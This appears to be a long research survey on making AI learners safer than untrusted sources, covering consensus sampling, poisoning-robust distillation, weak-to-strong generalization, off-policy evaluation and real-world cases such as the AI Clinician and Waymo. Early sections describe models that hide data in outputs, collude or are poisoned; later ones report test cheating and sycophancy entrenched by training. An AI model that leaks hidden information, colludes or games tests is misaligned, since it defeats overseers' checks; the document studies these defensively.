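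Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling with three sources of pictures. Two were ordinary, and the third hid a 20-digit card number in every picture. Picking a source at random would return a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned none on 30 prompts, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. But 30 prompts are too few to rule out a failure rate of around 10%, and the two ordinary sources were the same model, so they agreed perfectly.

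Hostile models can still influence which acceptable answer comes out. Kalai and colleagues prove that this influence can leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits per answer, or about 3.5 bits with R = 10. The card number took 67 bits, so leaking it would require at least 20 answers. The guarantee covers each prompt separately, and small leaks and risks add up over many prompts.

### Safe models have to overlap

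The overlap between a group of models measures how much they agree. It is the sum, over all answers, of the lowest probability that any of the models gives each answer. The overlap is 1 if the models are identical and 0 if there is no answer that all of them can give. In the five-model example, the two bad models give every safe answer a probability of 0, so Z is about a third of the overlap between the three good ones. Getting Z = 0.3 therefore requires an overlap of about 0.9. Even if the good models were identical, the algorithm would reject about two thirds of its draws.

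Relying on agreement between sources is much harder for long answers. Vyas and colleagues trained two small language models on separate parts of the same web text. At each token, the two models shared roughly 80–85% of their probability on average. If the overlap shrank by that factor with every token, they would share less than a millionth of their probability over 100 tokens. In practice it shrinks more slowly, because a model that sees an unfamiliar style at the start of an answer tends to continue in that style.

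Narang and colleagues' tests show how much answer length matters. They ran consensus sampling on four fine-tuned versions of one model, with s = 1 and up to 20 rounds. It returned about 90% of answers on a task with short, fixed formats, but only one or two of 80 medical answers. With one harmful model among the four and s = 3, it returned 78 of the 80, of which one was bad. However, the three good models had learned from the same data, so they overlapped more than independently built models would.

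Kalai and colleagues suggest several ways to increase overlap. For example, a small model that is unlikely to hide anything could write all the answers, using short hints from larger models.

### A version that always answers

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (Cui, Fu and colleagues, 2026) criticises consensus sampling for abstaining too often and for being vulnerable to models that an attacker controls. Its alternative, reliable consensus sampling, starts the same way but stores the answers it rejects. After R rejections, it shortlists up to s of the answers that came closest to acceptance. For each of these, it adds up the k − s highest probabilities that the models give it, then returns the answer with the highest total.

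Always answering adds a term to the risk bound, which becomes

R × (average risk of the s safest models) + (1 − Z)ᴿ × ρ,

where ρ is the chance that the fallback returns something unsafe. In the five-model example, the bound rises from 1% to as much as 3.8%. Cui and colleagues argue that the extra term becomes negligible as R grows, but this needs Z to be reasonably large. With Z = 0.001 and R = 10, the algorithm would use the fallback 99% of the time.

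The experiments simulated unsafe models by altering the probabilities of real ones. The figures below are averages over three settings, in which unsafe models were a minority, made up half the group, or colluded. The middle row follows from the other two.

| Share of requests | Consensus sampling | Reliable consensus sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Answer from a safe model | 12.6% | 77.4% |
| Answer from an unsafe model | 11.7% | 22.6% |
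| No answer | 75.8% | 0% |

Cui and colleagues describe this as a fivefold improvement in safety, which is true only if an abstention counts as a safety failure. Their method nearly doubled the share of requests answered by an unsafe model. If a wrong answer is much worse than no answer, the original algorithm did better.

The case for reliable consensus sampling is stronger on collusion. When the unsafe models worked together, the original consensus sampling took 1.5% of its outputs from safe models and about 15.6% from unsafe ones. But these figures show which kind of model produced each output, not whether it was harmful. The original guarantee still limits the harm, because an unsafe model's answer gets through only when other models also give it enough probability. The fallback in reliable consensus sampling has no such protection. It must have supplied about three quarters of that method's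 answers, since it starts exactly where the original would abstain.

### Agreement between datasets

Agreement can also help before a model is finished. Suppose a developer buys training data for the same task from four suppliers and doesn't know which are reliable. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, train models on separate parts of the data and have them vote on each token. This gives a guarantee against a limited number of poisoned examples, but one bad supplier may corrupt every example it sells, which could exceed that limit.

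Narang and colleagues' method, Multi-Source Consensus Distillation, is designed to handle bad suppliers. It assumes that the developer knows which supplier each example came from, and that more suppliers teach the wanted skill than teach any single unwanted behaviour (the support margin). If all four suppliers teach the skill, the margin holds even if three of them teach the same unwanted behaviour.

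1. The developer fine-tunes a separate teacher on each supplier's data, always starting from the same base model.
2. For every training prompt, the teachers jointly generate a new answer, one token at a time, under a rule that requires agreement.
3. The developer trains a fresh copy of the base model on the new answers.

The fresh copy doesn't inherit any teacher's weights, and users need to run only one model.

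Let πᵢ(v) be the probability that teacher i gives to the next token v, and π₀(v) the base model's. Narang and colleagues tested three main rules, each rescaling its scores to sum to 1.

- The minimum rule scores v by the lowest πᵢ(v).
- The base-relative rule looks at how each teacher has changed from the base model. If all of them have raised v, or all have lowered it, the rule applies the smallest of those changes to π₀(v). Otherwise the score is π₀(v).
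- The quorum rule scores v by the q-th highest πᵢ(v), so q teachers are enough to support a token.

Suppose the next token in a medical answer leads to either safe or harmful advice. The base model chooses harmful advice 5% of the time, a teacher with good data 4%, and a teacher with harmful data 60%. With four teachers, the chance of harmful advice is as follows.

| | One harmful teacher | Two | Three |
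|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 18% | 32% | 46% |
| Minimum | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| Base-relative | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Quorum of three | 4% | 9% | 60% |

The minimum rule gives the harmful advice 9% instead of 4% because a harmful teacher also lowers the safe advice's score from 96% to 40%. Rescaling 4 and 40 to sum to 100 gives about 9 and 91.

### How much of the safety comes from the base model

In the main test, four versions of Qwen2.5-7B all learned to identify the purpose of a user's request. Each also learned from either good or harmful medical advice. The table shows how many of 80 medical answers were bad.

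| | One harmful teacher | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on all the data together | 17 | 19 | 34 |
| Averaging the teachers' weights | 5 | 19 | 29 |
| Minimum | 8 | 13 | 13 |
| Base-relative | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Fresh student of the base-relative rule | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Quorum of three | 1 | 13 | 36 |

The fresh students gave bad medical answers 2.5–5.0% of the time. The rate was 2.5% even when three of the four teachers had harmful data, although those teachers gave bad answers 49–58% of the time. The students also identified about 87% of requests correctly, which was as good as their teachers and much better than the base model's 66%.

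But the base model gave only one bad medical answer in 80, so the base-relative rule had safe behaviour to return to when the teachers disagreed. With three harmful teachers, pooled training produced 34 bad answers. The minimum rule, which doesn't use the base model, cut that to 13, and the base-relative rule cut it to 3. So roughly two thirds of the improvement came from agreement alone, and the rest depended on the base model being safe. If the base model in the invented example chose harmful advice 50% of the time, the base-relative result would rise to 50%, while the minimum would stay at 9%.

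The students were therefore much safer than the harmful teachers, but there is no sign that they were safer than the model they started from. The developer gained a new skill without most of the harm that came with it. Narang and colleagues similarly found that hidden animal preferences, of the kind that subliminal learning passes on, were almost absent from the student.

The fresh student can be less safe than the rule used to train it. In another test with five harmful teachers and one good one, the base-relative rule gave 5 bad medical answers in 320, its student gave 12, and a model trained on all the data together gave 28.

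These rules answer almost every request because they can drop a disputed token without discarding the whole answer. But they have no guarantee comparable to consensus sampling's. If the teachers share 90% of their probability at each token, the minimum rule's rescaling can make a token up to 1/0.9 times as likely as it was under the safest teacher. Over 100 tokens, this could make a harmful answer about 38,000 times as likely. Low overlap therefore weakens the guarantee when a rule compares tokens, whereas a rule that compares whole answers abstains more often.

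### Setting the quorum

Requiring unanimity fails to pass on a skill if even one supplier doesn't teach it. Narang and colleagues tested this with a harmless stand-in for a skill, ending every answer with a joke. Only three of the four suppliers taught it. The minimum rule, which requires unanimity, produced the joke ending in none of 128 answers, while a quorum of three produced it in 104.

In the medical test, with the quorum unchanged, the number of bad answers out of 80 rose from 1 to 13 to 36 as the number of teachers sharing the harm rose from one to two to three. The quorum has to be larger than the number of teachers that share any one harm, and no larger than the number that teach the skill. A developer can check roughly how many teach the skill, but can only guess how many share a harm that nobody has noticed.

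Different wording causes a similar failure. When one supplier introduced its jokes with "Joke:" and another with "Humor:", the minimum rule kept only 5 of 128 endings. Counting similar phrases as support for one another raised this to 111. But someone then has to decide how similar two phrases must be, and if the standard is loose, a harmful answer could count as agreeing with a safe one.

### Sources that only look separate

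Like a majority vote, an agreement rule can't remove a flaw that all the sources share, such as dangerous advice that every supplier copied from the same website. The medical experiment didn't test how often sources share a flaw, because the support margin was built into its design. The harmful teachers all learned from one dataset and the good teachers from another, and within each group only the random seeds differed. Every teacher also saw the same examples of the skill. Datasets that different companies collect might share fewer harms or more.

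Models from different companies aren't necessarily independent either. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 language models by how well a file-compression program could exploit patterns common to their answers. On separate tests, the pairs with the least in common by this measure scored 0.086 for making the same mistakes, and the pairs with the most in common scored 0.167, where 0 is chance level. Differences in what the answers meant hardly predicted shared mistakes. The measure could help developers choose sources, but even the most different pairs shared mistakes more often than chance, and the tests measured accuracy, not harm.

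Choosing very different sources also has a drawback, because they tend to overlap less. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that models with the same base architecture share more errors. Narang and colleagues' teachers all came from one base model, so their token probabilities are easy to compare, but the teachers could also share any flaw the base model had.

A dishonest supplier can create false agreement by selling data under several names. If three of the four suppliers in the medical test were one company, that company could get its harmful advice past a quorum of three. It couldn't do so if all four had to agree, but it could stop the student from learning the skill by leaving that skill out of its data. Narang and colleagues didn't test suppliers who know the rule and design their data to get around it. Developers therefore need to check who owns their suppliers and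 where the data came from, because they can't work this out from the probabilities alone.

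## Can a capable learner correct the mistakes of weaker supervisors?

Agreement rules can fall back on a safe base model when the sources disagree, but a capable learner can sometimes do without such a rule. If it already understands a subject better than whoever labels its training data, it may end up more accurate than the labels. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalization. It works when the labeller's mistakes are scattered among correct labels on similar inputs, but it can fail to correct a consistent unsafe bias.

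### A weak teacher and a strong student

Future models may write programs too long and complicated for people to check, so people would have to train them with unreliable judgements. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI studied this problem by using a small model in place of the people. They trained the small model (the teacher) on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger pretrained model (the student) on those labels. The models came from the GPT-4 family, and their pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude.

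Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where the ceiling is the accuracy of the large model when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

| Task | Gap recovered with plain training |
|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students |
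| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest teachers, sometimes over 40% when teacher and student were close in size |
| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% |

Student models did better than their weaker teachers in nearly every setting. But their weakest result was on predicting preferences, the task closest to safety, because developers use these predictions to train models to behave well.

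Burns and colleagues did much better on the language tasks by also rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the median gap recovered rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. This method trains the student towards a mixture of the teacher's label and the student's current answer. Suppose the two have equal weight, the teacher gives a request a 70% chance of being dangerous, and the student answers "harmless". The target becomes a 35% chance of danger, so the student settles on "harmless". This avoids copying a mistake if the teacher was wrong, but suppresses a correct warning if the teacher was right.

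Longer training on the teacher's labels can make the student worse. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 15 more percentage points of the gap on the language tasks, but finding that moment requires correct labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) similarly concludes from theory that the teacher has to be accurate and well calibrated, and that the student should avoid training on the teacher's labels for too long.

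Burns and colleagues give two reasons their experiment may be easier than the real problem. The students were already trained on a lot of human text, which contains good answers to many of these tasks. Their training also included little that would help them imitate a small model's mistakes, whereas a future model will have learned human mistakes well and may be able to reproduce them easily.

### Why some wrong labels don't stick

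*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) explains how a student can be more accurate than the labels it learned from. Suppose a training set includes 100 dangerous requests, each worded ten ways, and the teacher wrongly labels 200 of these 1,000 versions harmless. The student understands that all ten versions of a request mean the same thing, so it gives them all the answer that fits most of their labels.

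| Where the 200 wrong labels fall | Teacher's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|
| Two in every group | 20% | 0% |
| All ten in each of 20 groups | 20% | 20% |
| Eight in each of 25 groups | 20% | 25% |

In the top row the student corrects every mistake, because it can't reproduce the two wrong labels in a group without getting the other eight wrong. In the middle row it learns every mistake. In the bottom row it is worse than its teacher, because it overrules the two correct labels in each of the 25 groups.

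A condition called expansion separates these cases. An input's neighbours are the inputs that resemble it. If any large enough set of correctly labelled inputs makes up a share p of all such inputs, its neighbours must include more than a share cp of all the mislabelled ones. A high c means that mistakes are spread among correct labels. In the top row c can be arbitrarily close to 1, but in the other two rows it is 0 because most of the correctly labelled requests have no mislabelled neighbours.

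For a student that always treats neighbours alike and fits the labels fairly well, Lang and colleagues prove that

student's error ≤ D + α(1 − 3c/2),

where D is how often the student disagrees with the labels and α is the teacher's error. For the three rows, the limits are 10%, 20% and 25%. The student in the top row does better than its limit, and the other two match theirs exactly.

Similar inputs can also make up for missing labels, which Lang and colleagues call coverage expansion. If the teacher labels only four of the ten rewordings and gets three right, the student gets all ten right, including the six the teacher didn't label. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) attributes much of the benefit to examples that contain both a pattern the teacher recognises and one that only the student can use. For instance, a teacher might flag requests that name a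 poison. If some of those requests also describe the poison's effects, the student can learn to flag such descriptions, even in requests that don't name the poison.

This depends on what the student already knows. To test the theory, Lang and colleagues used a crude teacher that labeled a film review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", and negative if the reverse was true. It left all other reviews unlabeled. A student that only counts words can reproduce this rule perfectly and learn nothing else. Their student instead used a pretrained model's representation of the whole review.

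| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Measured expansion (c) | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Teacher's error | 11% | 33% |
| Student's error on the same reviews | 4% | 35% |
| Student's error on reviews with no label | 16% | 29% |

In the worst of five training runs, the student corrected most of the teacher's mistakes on negative reviews but, on balance, none on positive ones. If the two kinds of review were equally common, the student's overall error would be 19.5%, compared with the teacher's 22%. But in a safety filter, the positive reviews might correspond to dangerous requests. The student would then raise fewer false alarms than its teacher but let slightly more of the dangerous requests through.

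### Why it is hard to tell in advance

A common summary of the theory, given in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025), is that

student's error ≤ teacher's error − (disagreement − ε).

A student that disagrees more with its teacher after training should have improved more, apart from a residual ε. But the residual can be large. A student can disagree with its teacher because it is more accurate or because it can't represent the right answer.

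Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, make this precise for simple linear students and squared error. The student inherits the part of the teacher's error that it can represent and drops the rest. In one of their examples, teachers with an average error of 5 produce a student with an error of either 3 or 6, so a developer who chose teachers by accuracy alone couldn't tell the two cases apart. These figures would arise if the teacher's error had parts of size 4 and 1, and the student had an error of 2 even with perfect labels. The student's error would then be 2 + 1 = 3 if it inherited the small part and 2 + 4 = 6 if it inherited the large part.

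Without some correct labels, a developer can't reliably tell whether training on a teacher's labels helped, even with unlimited unlabelled data. Li and Cai construct two worlds in which the inputs, the teachers' labels and the trained students are all identical. Training on a particular teacher's labels reduces the error by 3 in one world and increases it by 1 in the other. Without correct labels, any method of telling whether training helped is wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds. The missing information can be fairly small, though. To choose how much to trust each of m teachers, a developer needs to estimate at most m − 1 unknown quantities from correct labels, however large the student is.

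### Do safety properties improve as well?

Most of this research measures accuracy. Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Trust*, tested four other properties, using a language model with 14 million parameters to teach one with 410 million. Fairness meant predicting high incomes for men and women at similar rates. Two tests of robustness measured accuracy on text in unfamiliar styles, such as Shakespearean English, and on text altered to fool the model. Privacy meant not reproducing personal details from training emails. The researchers tried three approaches for each property, which were ordinary training, training only the teacher to have the property, and training both models to have it.

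| Was the student better than its teacher? | Ordinary training | Teacher trained for the property | Both trained for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | No | No | Yes |
| Unfamiliar styles | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Altered text | Yes | No | Yes |
| Privacy | No | No | No |

After ordinary training, the student was about as unfair as its teacher, as the expansion condition would suggest. A bias against women affects similar women in the same way, so there are few correct labels nearby to offset the errors. The student became fairer than its teacher only when the researchers gave it its own fairness objective. The improvement therefore came at least partly from that objective, and doesn't show that the student's prior knowledge corrected the bias.

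Robustness is closer to accuracy, and the larger model's knowledge did help with it. A teacher trained for robustness was 72% accurate on unfamiliar styles, and its student was 75% accurate. Privacy got much worse. An attack extracted 14% of the targeted text from a teacher trained to protect privacy and 44% from its student. Training the student to protect privacy as well cut its figure to 26%. Larger models memorise more of their training data, so this risk comes from their greater capability.

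In *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) had teacher models choose the less harmful of two answers, then trained stronger student models from the Llama family on those choices. They measured the share of the student's errors that were made confidently on questions where the teacher was unsure. This share ranged from 0.2% to 45.7% across two datasets and four combinations of training methods. The highest figure came from using reinforcement learning for both models, but a different combination was worst on the other dataset.

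Osooli and colleagues call these errors "blind-spot deception", although the measure doesn't show any intention to deceive. They also found that the share was higher when the student's confidence varied more between questions (a rank correlation of 0.93 over the eight settings). Some of this correlation follows from how the errors are defined, since a student whose confidence always stays near 50% can't be confidently wrong. The finding still matters for safety because a person who checks only the answers the student is unsure about would miss these errors.

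*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) found that larger teachers wrote safer training answers, but their students didn't become proportionally safer, even after further reinforcement learning. The paper attributes some unsafe behaviour to the model the student started from.

### A teacher that takes over only when it matters

In robotics, a weak teacher can also protect a student while it practises. Usually, the teacher takes control whenever the student does something the teacher wouldn't. This holds back a student that has found a better way to act. For example, if a cautious teacher always stays behind a slow car, the student can never learn to overtake.

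Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Guarded Policy Optimization With Imperfect Online Demonstrations*, have the teacher take over only when it expects to do significantly better. At each step, the method estimates two totals of future reward:

- V, if the teacher acts now and from then on;
- Q, if the student takes the next action and the teacher acts from then on.

The teacher takes over if V − Q is greater than a threshold ε. The learner can therefore overtake another car in a way the teacher never would, as long as the teacher could continue from there without losing much value.

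This rule guarantees a minimum reward during training. Each action the teacher allows loses at most ε by the teacher's own estimate. With discount factor γ, these losses add up to at most ε/(1 − γ), so the teacher and student together earn at least what the teacher would earn alone, minus that amount. In the driving experiments, ε was 1.2 and γ was 0.99, which allows a shortfall of up to 120, or six times the reward for reaching the destination.

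For safety, Xue and colleagues subtract η times the cost from the reward before applying the rule. With C for expected cost and J for expected reward, this gives

C(together) ≤ C(teacher) + ε / (η(1 − γ)) + [J(together) − J(teacher)] / η.

The last term allows more harm when the pair earns more reward than the teacher would alone. Suppose the teacher's cost is 5, η = 10, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, which makes the middle term 1. If the pair earns 30 more reward than the teacher would alone, the last term is 3 and the limit on the pair's cost is 5 + 1 + 3 = 9. So the theorem limits how much less safe the pair can be than the teacher, but it doesn't guarantee that the pair will be as safe.

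The guarantee also assumes that the estimates of V and Q are accurate. Xue and colleagues get them from 50,000 steps of the teacher driving with random noise added to its actions. The bound doesn't cover this stage. Ten networks make the estimates, and the teacher also takes over when the networks disagree strongly, since that suggests an unfamiliar situation.

No theorem shows that the student will surpass its teacher. In simulated driving, students did earn more reward than their teachers. They learned to drive about equally well whether the teacher was good, mediocre or poor, and they incurred less cost during training than students trained with two earlier takeover methods. But they could see the true reward and learn by trial and error, so their improvement didn't depend on using prior knowledge to correct the teacher. The comparison with the teacher also doesn't show whether the student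 was safer once it drove alone.

### What the learner brings with it

Prior knowledge can make up for situations missing from the demonstrations when they resemble familiar ones in the ways that matter for safety. A delivery robot built on a language model may have learned that underpasses flood, even though its operators never used one. That general knowledge doesn't establish whether a particular underpass floods. Even in the film-review experiment, the student's error rates on reviews with no label would be high for a safety system.

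Where labels are missing or a method lets the student overrule them, the student's own tendencies determine the outcome. Some methods deliberately rely on those tendencies. For example, *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses the strong model to determine whether it needs the weak labels. This helps if the model makes fewer mistakes than the teacher, but it is dangerous if the model is inclined to behave badly.

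Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens when a model learns from itself. They deliberately trained models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to misbehave in one of four ways, then trained them to be more consistent, using seven methods. The best methods reduced cheating on tests in about 80% of runs and broad misbehaviour in about 75%. But all seven usually made sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) worse, and reduced it in only 12–42% of runs. Africa and Mani suggest that this training removes bad behaviour when it is unstable but strengthens it when it is stable. For example, if a model gives a flattering answer half the time and always rates flattery above honesty, choosing the answer it rates highest out of three raises the flattering share to 87.5%.

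A learner can lose its safe tendencies when the labels are consistently bad. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, researchers fine-tuned two versions of GPT-4o on incorrect answers. One had had safety training, and the other had learned to comply with every request. Both became misaligned to a similar degree, so the earlier safety training gave no meaningful protection.

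## How can it be shown that a learner is safer than its demonstrators?

Serious harm is usually rare, so a learner can pass a short test without being safe. Developers can run more trials, reuse old recordings or monitor the learner after release, but these methods give much weaker evidence than they seem to.

### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose the learner is exactly as dangerous as its demonstrators, with a probability p of an unsafe event on each trip. It then completes n trips without one with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the learner's rate is lower than p, testers need a clean run so long that this probability is at most 5%:

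n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

With p = 1/10,000, that is about 30,000 trips. If the demonstrators were ten times safer, it would be 300,000. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock at the research organisation RAND, applied the same formula to American roads.

| Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without any such event | Miles to show a 20% improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 190 reported crashes | 1.6 million | 65 million |
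| 77 reported injuries | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| 1.09 deaths | 275 million | 11 billion |

The test in the last column allows for some accidents and has an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. Small improvements are much harder to detect. Showing that a car causes 5% fewer deaths would take 215 billion miles of driving.

A test that requires zero unsafe events also fails many learners that are safer. A learner with half the demonstrators' rate of unsafe events has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trips without one. Testers need about 47,000 trips to make the same claim if the learner has one unsafe event, and about 63,000 if it has two. They should fix the length of the test in advance, because anyone who keeps extending it until the results look good has far more than a 5% chance of passing a learner that is no safer.

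These figures treat the demonstrators' rate of unsafe events as known, but testers usually have to estimate it too. Suppose the demonstrators and the learner make equal numbers of trips and the learner has no unsafe events. The demonstrators must then have at least five before chance is an unlikely explanation, because if both were equally safe, all five events would be the demonstrators' only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). If the demonstrators average one event in 10,000 trips, each side needs about 50,000 trips. The human rate also changes over time. Kalra and Paddock note that American road deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

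Trials of a language model are easy to run, but somebody has to judge the answers. If the judge detects only half of the harmful ones, the required number of trials with no detected harm doubles from 30,000 to 60,000. The prompts also need to vary, because 30,000 answers to the same 300 prompts test only 300 situations.

### Judging a new policy from old recordings

Testing a robot on the street exposes people to it before anyone knows that it is safe. Off-policy evaluation tries to avoid this by estimating a new policy's cost from recordings of the old one. The basic method reweights the recorded trajectories:

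Ĵ(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢCᵢ, where wᵢ = ∏ π(a | s) / π_D(a | s).

Cᵢ is the cost of recorded trip i, π is the learner's policy, and π_D is the demonstrators' policy. The product runs over all steps of the trip, so a trip that the learner would make twice as often as the demonstrators counts twice.

Suppose a route has ten junctions. The operators wait at each junction half the time, and the learner would wait 90% of the time. Each recorded wait multiplies a trip's weight by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each rushed crossing multiplies it by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2.

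| Waits in the trip | Expected number in 1,000 recordings | Weight of each | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 357 | 35% |
| 9 | 10 | 40 | 39% |
| 8 | 44 | 4.4 | 19% |
| 7 or fewer | 945 | under 0.5 | 7% |

About 11 of the 1,000 trips carry nearly three quarters of the weight. The single trip with ten waits would add 0.357 to the learner's estimated cost per trip if it included an accident with a cost of 1, and nothing otherwise. By a standard measure, the 1,000 recordings are about as informative as seven trips by the learner.

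Several methods reduce this problem. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n, which introduces some bias but can make the estimate much more stable. *Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling* (2019) estimates how often the new policy would reach each state, so the weights no longer multiply over the whole trip. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) uses the reweighted recordings to correct a model's predictions.

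None of these methods can give evidence about actions the demonstrators never took. They also need the probability of each recorded action, which developers have to estimate when the demonstrators are people. That estimate will be wrong if the demonstrators reacted to something missing from the recordings, such as the mirror opposite the blind driveway.

### Changing the policy only when the evidence is strong

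A low estimate of a new policy's harm isn't enough to justify adopting it, because the estimate may be low by chance. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) describes the usual remedy, which is to calculate a bound on the new policy's performance that holds with a chosen level of confidence. The developer keeps the current policy unless the bound shows that the new one is better. For safety, the upper bound on the learner's harm must be lower than the demonstrators' harm.

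*Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) uses a bound of this kind, known as the empirical Bernstein inequality. For costs, the upper limit is

Ĵ + √(2V ln(2/δ) / n) + 7b ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)),

where V is the variance of the weighted costs, b is the largest value that a weighted cost could take, and δ is the accepted chance that the true cost is higher than the limit.

In the ten-junction example, b is 357 if a trip's cost lies between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.05, the last term is about 3,070/n. Showing that the learner's rate is below one in 10,000 would therefore take over 30 million recorded trips, even if none of them included any harm. Testing the learner directly would take 30,000 trips without harm. Tighter bounds exist, but any method that relies on reweighting works poorly when the learner behaves very differently from its demonstrators.

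*Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation* tested this kind of rule on a simulated car that has to climb a hill. With ordinary reweighting, the rule led to little improvement because it couldn't approve policies very different from the current one. With the doubly robust estimate, it approved better policies. The current policy acted at random, though, so it was easy to improve on.

*Bootstrapping with Models* needs far less data. It repeatedly resamples the recordings, learns a model of the environment from each sample and measures how much the resulting estimates vary. But its confidence levels are approximate, and resampling can't reveal dangers, such as accidents, that never appear in the recordings.

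Developers also need to set aside some recordings for the final test. If they try 20 policies that are no safer than the demonstrators, each with an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes.

### The AI Clinician

Medicine has many records of imperfect decisions and good reasons not to experiment freely on patients. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. In 2018, Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician, which used reinforcement learning to recommend doses of both.

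According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, the system learned from the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients in Boston. It sorted each patient into one of 750 states for every four-hour block of treatment. In held-out records, patients were less likely to die when their doctors' doses matched its advice. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applied at the Point of Care* took this as a sign that such systems could far exceed a doctor's lifetime of experience.

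Critics objected that the apparent gains rested on doses doctors had rarely tried and on weak evaluation. The system chose among 25 combinations of doses, which made 18,750 pairs of state and treatment, more than the number of patients. Each patient contributed several blocks, but doctors heavily favour some doses, which leaves little evidence about the others. Treatment that matches the system's recommendations from start to finish is rarer still. If doctors gave the recommended doses half the time, independently in each block, only about 17 of the 17,083 patients would receive them for ten blocks in a row.

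Comparing patients who did and didn't receive the recommended doses can also be misleading. Suppose half of the patients are mildly ill and have a 5% chance of dying, and half are severely ill and have a 40% chance, whatever dose they get. If the doctors' doses match the advice for 80% of the mild patients and 20% of the severe ones, mortality is 12% among patients whose doses matched and 33% among the rest. The advice appears to save lives even though the dose has no effect on survival. Researchers can adjust for recorded signs of severity, but not for everything a doctor notices at the bedside.

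Later work measures safety more directly but still relies on old records. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, defined four hazards in sepsis treatment and checked how often the AI Clinician's advice would create them. For three of the hazards, the AI Clinician recommended fewer hazardous decisions than doctors had made, and for the fourth there was no significant difference. Retraining it with penalties for these hazards made it safer by the same measure. This is evidence that a learner can avoid specified mistakes more often than its demonstrators did, but it doesn't show that patients would do better.

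Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, still called evaluation a severe challenge for learned sepsis treatments. A later review, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, found that most evidence on using AI to guide fluids was retrospective. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression* calls for prospective evaluation of methods like the AI Clinician before hospitals use them.

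Some sepsis software has had prospective tests. In a study of over 590,000 patient encounters, summarised in *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when doctors acted on an alert within three hours than when they didn't. But that system detects sepsis rather than recommending doses, and the doctors who acted quickly may have differed from the rest in other ways.

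A randomised trial would avoid this problem by choosing at random which patients' doctors see the advice. It wouldn't need to be very large, because deaths from sepsis are common. If mortality were 30% and the advice reduced it to 27%, a trial with about 3,500 patients in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### Driverless cars

Driving provides far more direct evidence. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes its mileage and crashes. The most recent peer-reviewed comparison it cites, by Kusano and colleagues in 2025, covered 56.7 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports that its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 96% fewer injury crashes at junctions.

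The company has since applied the same methods to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The human figures come from police records in the same cities, excluding motorways. Waymo adjusts them for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises the figure for injury crashes on the assumption that people fail to report 32% of them. Without that assumption, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. The result has also been stable, as the reduction was already 80% in a comparison at 7.1 million miles (*Where ADS Crashes Differ*, 2026).

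Waymo had about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. With so few crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 99%. The company says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison of deaths alone. Its mileage is close to the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's table, but that figure applies only if there are no deaths.

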